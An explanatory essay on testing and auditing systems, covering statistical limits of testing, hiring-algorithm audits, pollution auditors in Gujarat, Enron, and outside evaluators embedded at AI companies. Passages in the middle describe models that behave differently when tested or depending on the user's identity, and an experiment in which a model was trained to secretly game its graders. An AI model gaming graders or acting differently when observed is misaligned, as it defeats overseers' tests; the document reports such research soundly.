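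The authority then attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each decision, which convinces people that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. He hides them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. She says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the colours differ, though he still doesn't know which ball is red.

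The tax authority proves that the rule in the envelope, applied to this person's return, leads to this decision. Modern methods replace the repeated questions with a single file that anyone can check. The authority can't quietly make an exception for a friend or invent a new rule after a complaint, and a court can later order it to open the envelope.

Commitments could also protect records. If Fujitsu had published a commitment to the Post Office's branch accounts every night, subpostmasters could have shown later whether someone had changed them.

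None of this shows that the rule is fair or the data correct. In 2011 the US State Department cancelled the results of its green-card lottery because a faulty program had picked most of the winners from the first two days of applications. The department could have committed to that program and proved that it ran the program exactly as written. Secrecy also makes faults harder to find. zkSecurity warns that when a program run this way has a bug, outsiders see little more than meaningless numbers, so its developers need to be sure beforehand that it is correct.

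### How much failure-free testing can show

Testers need only a way to recognise failures, not a complete specification, and they examine the real system rather than a model of it. But their tests leave uncertainty about everything they did not try.

Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of cases. The chance that it passes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

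(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1 in 1,000. A system that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every trial. The true rate could be much lower, but the trials don't show that it is.

This is good enough for many purposes, but not for the most dangerous systems. By the same rule, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to support the aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Ten thousand aircraft flying without a break could accumulate those hours in 34 years, but they would presumably carry passengers, who would be exposed to the risk before testing had shown that the aircraft met the standard.

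Butler and Finelli made this argument in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, and calculated that a single system that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. They also considered whether engineers could extrapolate from the rate at which they find and repair bugs. For six experimental programs, engineers would need between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find the last bug they had to remove.

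Faster testing helps with some systems. If a program handles only one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's estimate falls to about 16 months. But flight-control software typically handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed would save no time. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that anyone can claim only "relatively modest" reliability on scientific grounds. Claims of one failure in a billion hours must therefore rest largely on evidence about a system's design, including proofs, and on the assumptions behind that evidence.

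The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. A million trials of a patient alert without a failure at one hospital would not put an upper limit on its failure rate at another where nurses work differently. The rule also doesn't cover attacks, because attackers don't pick inputs at random. A fault that affects one input in a billion is a serious danger if someone can work out which one.

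### Models that respond to who is asking

AI models are also difficult to test because they can respond to signs of who is using them or why. Anthropic warns that a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. An August 2026 study published by the research organisation Transluce found that a model's behaviour can also depend on who the user appears to be.

In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The models learned the user's identity from details such as an email address and a short note about the user's job. In one task, a model chose what to do in an ethical dilemma and then said how confident it was that it would really act that way.

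On average, the models' confidence was 1.4 percentage points lower with well-known AI figures than with ordinary users. Some individuals had much larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence was 5 points lower, and the model was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. With the linguist Emily Bender, it was 14 points more likely to do so.

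The researchers then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from several companies. Reported confidence was lower with Askell for 22 of the models, and the difference was statistically significant for 16 of those. The newest GPT and Claude models rarely mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning, so anyone monitoring only that reasoning would usually have missed the effect.

Most of these differences are small, and a model's stated confidence is not the same as its conduct. The researchers found no obvious harm in the situations they tested. But many safety tests use invented names and companies, so they can't detect behaviour that depends on a real person's identity.

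Suppose a model recognises 1% of its users and fails on 5% of their requests, but never fails for anyone else. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 2,000. Three thousand tests with invented users would all pass, however often the company repeated them. Three thousand requests drawn at random from real use would reveal the fault about 78% of the time, and tests that deliberately used well-known people's identities would find it much sooner.

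## What an audit examines and what auditors need to see

A company can run good tests and ignore the results, or test one version of a model and release another. An audit can catch either failure, because auditors examine what the people responsible for a system did as well as what the system does.

### An audit from start to finish

Suppose a supermarket chain uses a vendor's software to score job applicants from 0 to 100, and interviews only those who score at least 70. The chain hires an auditor to find out whether the software disadvantages women or any racial group.

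The auditor begins with the scope, or what the audit will cover. Here it might be version 4 of the software, as the chain used it for shop jobs in New York from January to June 2026. A narrow scope can make a true result misleading. Raji and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that claimed 100% accuracy across all demographic groups, measured by a civil-liberties organisation's method. Even if the claim was true, it had no bearing on the legal actions over how Clearview obtained its photographs.

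The auditor also needs criteria. One might be that no group's selection rate falls below 80% of the highest group's rate. Another might be the chain's own policy that a recruiter reads every application before rejecting it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to choose their own measures instead of only confirming the company's. Otherwise a company could pick measures it already does well on.

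The auditor then collects evidence, such as every application, score and decision, the applicants' sex and race where known, and a log of changes to the software's settings. Records can be incomplete, so a careful auditor might compare the number of applications in the file with the number of confirmation emails the chain sent. For the tests, she recalculates the selection rates from the raw records and might also submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

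Interviews can reveal what the records alone would not. Recruiters might tell the auditor that they never open an application with a score below 70, whatever the policy requires. She can then look for rejections that went out within seconds of an application arriving.

Each finding ties evidence to a criterion. One finding might be that the chain rejected 6,200 applicants whose applications nobody had opened, contrary to its policy. The chain sees a draft and responds, perhaps by showing that 300 of those applications were duplicates. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a chance to correct factual errors but no undue influence over the conclusions. They also expect companies will often fix problems before the auditor publishes. Applicants benefit from these fixes, but the published report should still mention the original fault, or readers will think the chain was more careful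 than it was.

The published opinion has to be exact about how much the auditor knows. "We found no evidence of bias in six months of records" is a weaker claim than "the software is unbiased". Brundage and colleagues recommend a standard report that covers the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would get the full report, and the public would get a summary without sensitive details.

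In the follow-up, the auditor checks whether recruiters now open the applications. The opinion also needs to state when it expires, because applicants can learn little from it once the vendor releases version 5 or the chain raises its cutoff to 80. For AI companies, Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as management, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of behaviour that can change daily.

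### Auditing a model, its use or the organisation

An auditor could examine the vendor's model by running it on a standard set of applications. To examine the chain's use of it, she would need information on the chain's cutoff, applicants and recruiters' habits. An audit of the organisation would cover who may change the cutoff, whether anyone reads complaints, and whether the vendor warns its customers about faults. A good result for the model doesn't guarantee a good result for its use, because another customer could run the same software with a different cutoff and reject far more women.

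Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors of frontier AI should judge the company as a whole. An auditor might find a company's public chatbot well controlled but miss an internal version with wider permissions. The company might also change what the chatbot can do after the audit by switching on a new tool. A model that refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat may still contribute to harm when other software links many of its actions together. A company can also protect its public product well but store the model's weights carelessly. A thief who took the weights could run the model without safeguards, and at least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen.

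The criteria for a broad audit can become vague. Raji and colleagues point to audits of companies' environmental, social and governance records, which cover so much that certification can become "cheap talk". An auditor can check precisely whether a filter blocks a dangerous request, but two auditors might reasonably disagree about whether a company has a good safety culture. Broad audits of AI companies are therefore most useful when they include specific questions, such as whether anyone released a model over a safety team's written objection.

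### What happened when researchers named companies

Outsiders can audit some models without the company's help. In the "Gender Shades" study (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed a person's gender from a photograph of their face. They used photographs of members of parliament and found that the software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. They named the companies in the published results.

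In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three companies' software in August 2018. All three had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and overall error rates by 5.72 to 8.3 points.

Raji and Buolamwini also tested software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered. Amazon's software made errors on 31.37% of the darker-skinned women and Kairos's on 22.50%, although their overall error rates were 8.66% and 6.60%. If the whole industry had been improving at the same pace, these two companies should have done about as well as the ones in the first study.

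This is fairly good evidence that publicity made the named companies act. It is not conclusive, because nobody had tested Amazon's and Kairos's software on these photographs before, and two companies make a small comparison group. The named companies also knew how the researchers had tested them, so their software may have improved more on this test than in general use. The study also did not address whether anyone should use such software, for example to sort people in a crowd, which greater accuracy does not settle.

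### A bias calculation

For hiring software, auditors usually start with selection rates. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply to the supermarket chain, and the software selects 200 of the men and 140 of the women for interview. The rates are 40% and 28%. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group:

impact ratio for women = 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70

Under the "four-fifths rule", US enforcement agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The chain would have needed to select 160 women to reach 0.8. The threshold is only a rule of thumb, and its future is uncertain. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a federal memo in June argued that enforcement based on unequal outcomes contradicts Title VII, the main US law against job discrimination.

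The ratio doesn't reflect how many people applied. If only 50 men and 50 women had applied, and the software had selected 20 of the men and 14 of the women, the ratio would still be 0.70. But software that gave everyone the same 34% chance of selection would produce a gap of six or more people about a quarter of the time. With 500 men and 500 women, it would produce a gap of 60 or more less than once in 10,000 times.

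The ratio also doesn't show whether the software picks good workers. Choosing applicants by lottery would produce a ratio close to 1 but wouldn't help the chain find good workers. A ratio of 0.70 might come from a test of lifting heavy crates, and the auditor would have to ask whether the job requires that lifting.

An audit's choice of cutoff can hide a disparity. Some audits measure the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Suppose that 52% of the men and 48% of the women do, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92. If the chain interviews only the top 10% of the same applicants, it might interview 13% of the men and 7% of the women, a ratio of 0.54. An audit that used the median would understate the disparity in who gets an interview.

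Missing information can matter even more. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) calculated how far it could move the published ratios. In the example, suppose another 200 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women and the software rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 140/700, or 20%, and the ratio 0.50. If it selected them all, the rate would be 340/700, or 49%, and the ratio 1.21. The true ratio is probably well inside this range, but the auditor can't tell where.

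### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios by sex and race every year. Employers must also publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software, although other discrimination laws still apply.

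For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched employers' websites in late 2023 as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. The rates were only slightly higher among the 267 employers with openings in the city at the time, of which 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The researchers drew the sample mainly from employers that had hired Cornell University graduates, so other kinds of employers may differ.

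These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. The law applies only when software "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers use the same software. One gives the score 60% of the weight in its decisions and the interview 40%, and the other does the reverse. Only the first needs an audit, and outsiders can't see the weights.

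An employer with no posted audit might therefore not use such software, might have decided that it is exempt, or might be breaking the law. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere.

Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. A single continuing violation costs at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a low impact ratio on a company's website could help rejected applicants win much more than that in a lawsuit. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits the students found were below 0.8. Yet auditors told researchers in a related study that many of the tools on the market fall below that threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. One employer took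 down an audit in which two groups' ratios were below 0.8. The published audits are probably a flattering sample, though the researchers could not prove it. Lawmakers could protect employers from lawsuits over the audits they publish, but this would take useful evidence away from applicants who had suffered discrimination.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. The difference from the earlier result is smaller than it looks, since most audits report many ratios and one low ratio is enough for an audit to count. The larger problem was that 83% of the audits lacked data on the sex or race of some applicants. If all of these applicants in an audit belonged to whichever group was being assessed, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If they instead resembled the other applicants, the figure was 28%.

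Some of the audits revealed almost nothing about the employers that posted them. The law lets employers pool their data with other users of the same software, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data, and in one audit the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave it to auditors to decide how they get access to an algorithm, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. Most employers lease their software, so the auditor they hire often can't see the vendor's code or training data.

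Enforcement was weak too. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city agency in charge and called its enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The agency relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline about hiring software never reached the agency. Applicants who did not know that software had scored them were also unlikely to complain.

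The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It has since gained money, staff and a research division, and algorithmic decisions are among its priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). It may now catch more defective audits. But the law did little to change employers' behaviour because its scope was narrow, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, and better inspections won't help with employers that the law doesn't cover. Employers in New York mostly chose whether to take part, unlike the companies that Buolamwini and Gebru selected for testing.

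### What different kinds of access reveal

An auditor who can only submit inputs and read outputs can still learn a lot. That access was enough for the facial analysis studies, which measured how often the software was wrong and about whom. The method works less well when the auditor needs to know why a system behaves as it does. If a chatbot doesn't explain how to make a poison when asked, the model may lack the information, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. Brundage and colleagues therefore want even short audits of frontier AI to give auditors several versions of the model and the ability to turn such filters off.

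Access to a model's internals lets auditors run more kinds of tests. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text. An auditor who can see these probabilities may notice that the model nearly gave a dangerous answer, even if it never gave one in the test. With the weights, she can also measure activity inside the network or train the model further. If a model does badly on a test of hacking skill but becomes very good at hacking after a little extra training, it may already have had the ability. "Gray-box" access covers some of a model's internals, and "white-box" access covers all of them. Neither makes a neural network as readable as ordinary code, so what auditors learn depends on how good their tools are.

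Documents and staff are the best sources on what a company knew and did. Boeing's records revealed that one of its own pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator, which no test of the 737 MAX's software could have shown. At an AI company, auditors might compare the full list of safety tests with the ones the company published, or ask an engineer whether anyone has ever used the procedure for stopping a release. Documents can make events look more orderly than they were, and employees can be loyal or afraid, so auditors need to compare what the documents say with what employees tell them.

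An experiment in 2025 suggests how much access can matter. Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the automated graders used in training, even where the graders were mistaken. The model had learned, for example, that these graders favoured recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate to recipes. Four teams of researchers who did not know the objective had about three days to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed.

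Only one team was in the restricted group, so the difference could partly reflect skill or luck. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so their success alone doesn't show which mattered more. The teams also knew there was something to find, which auditors of a real model usually don't. Still, the experiment tested auditors on a fault the organisers already understood, and few other audit methods have been tested this way.

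Companies worry that auditors with deep access will leak their secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest methods from other industries, such as having auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored computers. In company mergers, a small "clean team" sees a rival's confidential data but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Auditors also need to keep their tests secret, because a company that sees them could train its next model to pass. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a system designed to protect both sides' secrets, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

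### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can both report finding no serious problems, even if one spent three weeks with a chatbot and the other spent a year inside the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers could tell such reports apart.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What auditors could still miss | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
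|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; outputs from several versions of a system and some internal information | Three weeks of tests gave no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | Feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals, detailed safety documents and interviews across the company | The company's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
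| AAL-3, high | Years; all models, records and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | The company has made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks on hardware | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

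At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's word for anything they can't test, and some professions would not call this an audit. An AAL-1 review can uncover dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat some of the company's tests, check that the model they examined is the one customers use, and ask staff how decisions really happen. This should expose carelessness and selective reporting of good results, but a company determined to deceive the auditors could probably succeed.

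The two higher levels are meant to deal with deception. One of their main tools is compute accounting, which means tracking what a company's computer chips have been used for. Training a frontier model takes a lot of computing, so a large block of unexplained use could point to a model the auditors have not seen. At AAL-4, auditors would also take some chips apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think this level might one day be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

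AAL-3 and AAL-4, the two higher levels, were not available when the paper was written. It described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible, and its dates for both assumed that large investments would begin soon. It recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced systems.

The levels mostly measure how hard it would be for a company to mislead its auditors, not how safe its AI is. Even if a company hid nothing, an AAL-3 audit could miss an unknown weakness in the best available methods for controlling a model's behaviour. The lists of what each level can detect are predictions. Researchers could test them as Marks and his colleagues tested their four teams, by planting faults in a system or false entries in its records and counting how many the auditors found.

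### Legal protection for outside researchers

An auditor under contract has the company's permission to attack its system. An academic or journalist who does the same may be breaking the terms of use, and the company could close her account or sue. Some will decide the research isn't worth the risk, particularly if the results might embarrass the company. Raji and colleagues therefore list legal immunity, along with access, among the privileges that can help auditors work and protect them from retaliation.

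A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. For example, a researcher might have to avoid collecting other users' data and give the company time to fix a flaw before publishing it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor had requested, argued that safe harbours for outside evaluators could bring out more information than companies' own disclosures. Brundage and colleagues also support them, but only for researchers who follow established good practice.

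Deciding who qualifies is difficult. Under loose conditions, a criminal caught breaking into a system could claim to have been testing it, while strict conditions may exclude the people who find the most faults. Raji and colleagues criticised the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, for giving special access only to academic researchers, since journalists and campaign groups have also exposed serious faults. Rules about conduct seem better than rules about job titles, because journalists can protect users' data as well as academics can.

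A company can promise not to sue researchers without waiting for a law, but its promise doesn't bind prosecutors. This matters most for "strict liability" offences, where good intentions are no defence. Someone who tests whether an image generator will produce sexual images of children could commit a crime by generating one, or by sending it to the company as proof. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that only one gave any guidance about such material.

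Their survey also shows that researchers have little protection when they report more ordinary flaws. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously, although nine allowed public disclosure. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know that some of these systems existed. To report a flaw that affects several companies' models, a researcher might have to fill in a separate form for each company, and the forms ranged from 7 to 53 questions. Longpre and colleagues have built a shared form that allows anonymity and can send one report to several organisations. It should save researchers time, but it doesn't give them permission to run the test.

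## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An outside audit helps only people who have reason to trust the auditor. A patient who can't judge a hospital's software usually can't judge an audit of it either, so she still relies on a stranger's word. Relying on the auditor instead of the designer is worthwhile if the auditor has less reason to hide faults and is likely to notice faults that the designer missed.

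An auditor's independence can concern money, loyalty or error. She is independent in money if her income doesn't depend on what she reports. She is independent in loyalty if she owes the designers nothing as a friend, colleague or ally, and independent in error if she isn't prone to the same mistakes.

Suppose a retired professor reviews a bank's loan model for free. She has no financial reason to write a favourable report, but the lead developer was her favourite student, so she isn't impartial. She would probably also miss the same errors he did, because he learned his methods from her. A consultant who knows nobody at the bank has no such loyalty, but he has a financial reason to be lenient if he hopes the bank will hire him again next year.

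Evaluators can also depend on whoever supplies their computing power, data and access to models, as Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* In a 2025 international test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record that Kenya ran the models itself. An evaluator that depends on others to run the models may be free to publish but unable to repeat a test when the result looks wrong.

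### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on paying auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state regulator.

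*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator on an experiment with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 they chose about half of the plants at random for a new system with four parts:

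1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Technical staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew about these "back-checks" but not when they would happen.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

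The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers back-checked a sample of these plants too, so the researchers could compare the two systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

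The new system cut these false reports by about 80% but did not end them, since 39% of the auditors' particulate readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new rules, so the improvement was not simply due to more honest auditors joining the scheme.

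Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time, compared with under 10% for plants less than 50% over the limit. Accurate audits therefore seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

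The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Some separate evidence supports accuracy pay. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year under the new system but not under the old one. However, the researchers did not assign that part at random, so something else that changed at the same time might have caused the jump.

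### From smoke to software

Software auditors have much the same incentive to please their clients as pollution auditors do. The New York employers in the hiring audits also choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor known for finding bias might lose business.

Back-checks are harder to apply to AI audits. Two engineers who measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument should get similar results, which can be compared with a legal limit. But competent auditors might reasonably disagree about whether an AI company's safeguards are adequate, so a disagreement alone doesn't show who is wrong. Paying auditors to match each other could also discourage an unusual but correct finding.

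A second auditor can repeat some parts of a software audit, much as they could repeat a smoke measurement. For example, they can recalculate selection rates from the same applications or rerun a test on the same version of a model. Random back-checks and paying auditors for accuracy could work well for these tasks. For broader judgements, the supervising body could test whether auditors find planted faults, as Samuel Marks and his colleagues did.

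Random assignment also needs a supply of qualified auditors. More than 30 firms took part in Gujarat each year, but few organisations can examine a frontier AI company in depth. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better when a client is complicated and takes time to understand, although a long assignment gives the auditor more time to grow close to the client.

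### Arthur Andersen and Enron

In the Gujarat scheme, small audit firms competed on price. Arthur Andersen, by contrast, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and had a reputation to protect, but it still approved the accounts of the American energy company Enron while Enron hid debts in partnerships it controlled. In November 2001, Enron cut its reported profits for the previous four years by almost $600 million. It filed for bankruptcy the next month.

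Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, of which $27 million was for consulting and other non-audit work. The total was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm had far more to lose from a scandal than from losing Enron. But Enron was the largest client of Andersen's Houston office, whose partners had much more to lose if Enron left. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off Enron matters.

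Andersen's loyalty to Enron was also a problem. Andersen's staff had permanent offices in Enron's headquarters, and many of Enron's accountants had previously worked for Andersen. After the scandal broke, Andersen employees destroyed Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then Andersen had given up auditing.

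Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board registers firms that audit public companies, inspects samples of their work, and can fine or ban them. The audited companies pay most of the board's costs through a compulsory levy. The act also restricts the consulting work an auditor may do for a client and requires the partner in charge to hand the audit over to another partner after five years.

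Companies still choose and pay their auditors, although a committee of independent directors now makes the choice. Three former heads of the US securities regulator argued for requiring companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) gives evidence that the inspections help. It compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whom worked in countries whose governments kept the inspectors out. Auditors whom the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls.

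Inspectors still find many poor audits. In 39% of the audits they reviewed in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support the opinion. This figure overstates the problem across all audits, since inspectors choose many cases because they look risky.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposes that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access an employee has. These "embedded evaluators" would check whether the company follows its safety practices and keeps its promises. They would also report incidents and help assess how the company trains its models. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. He committed Anthropic to the plan immediately and called on governments to require it of other companies.

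In October, six employees of the nonprofit evaluator METR moved into Anthropic's offices. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic describes independent evaluators as people who hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally.

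That definition covers financial ties better than loyalty. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, expects evaluators to get a desk at the company and enjoy Friday drinks with its staff. He told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that eventually "the staffers become almost your friends". The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also says that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are useless on their own. Evaluators therefore befriend staff through the same conversations that teach them how the company works.

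Banking is a precedent, but it also suggests that auditors can be independent of a company and still defer to it. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim reported to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that its supervisors were too deferential to the banks they oversaw. The supervisors were public employees whom the banks could not dismiss.

Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR. Partly for this reason, the blogger Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check on the company. Gyges also argues that METR's roughly 35 employees are far too few to watch a company with thousands. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them.

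METR doesn't take cash from AI companies, but it accepts free tokens, the units in which the companies bill for use of their models. Gyges considers this a form of payment, and it is at least a form of dependence if METR could not afford the same work without the tokens. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a programme at the RAND Corporation, to a charitable funder whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. Gyges concedes there is no proof the money was meant for METR from the start.

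METR's published work is the best reply to doubts about its independence. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But the review found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Friendship and free tokens evidently did not stop METR from publishing these findings. However, outsiders can't know how many criticisms evaluators softened or never made, and METR wrote the May review before its staff moved in.

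The reply doesn't answer the objection that Anthropic can send the evaluators away, though Amodei has since partly answered it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* includes embedded evaluators among five principles for AI legislation, and a law could stop a company from removing an evaluator who displeased it. Until such a law exists, Karpf (2026) has reason to ask, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, whether the industry should police itself. He notes that Amodei's company is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

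### The dispute over redactions

Anthropic may also remove information from evaluators' reports if it is proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive. Amodei says the company can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Chiodo thinks reserving any right to remove information defeats the purpose, and Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial rather than technical.

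The first major test came in November, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

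METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. That could be a good safety reason, since faster rivals might take more risks. But a company would also want to withhold such details for commercial reasons, and readers can't tell which reason led to a particular cut.

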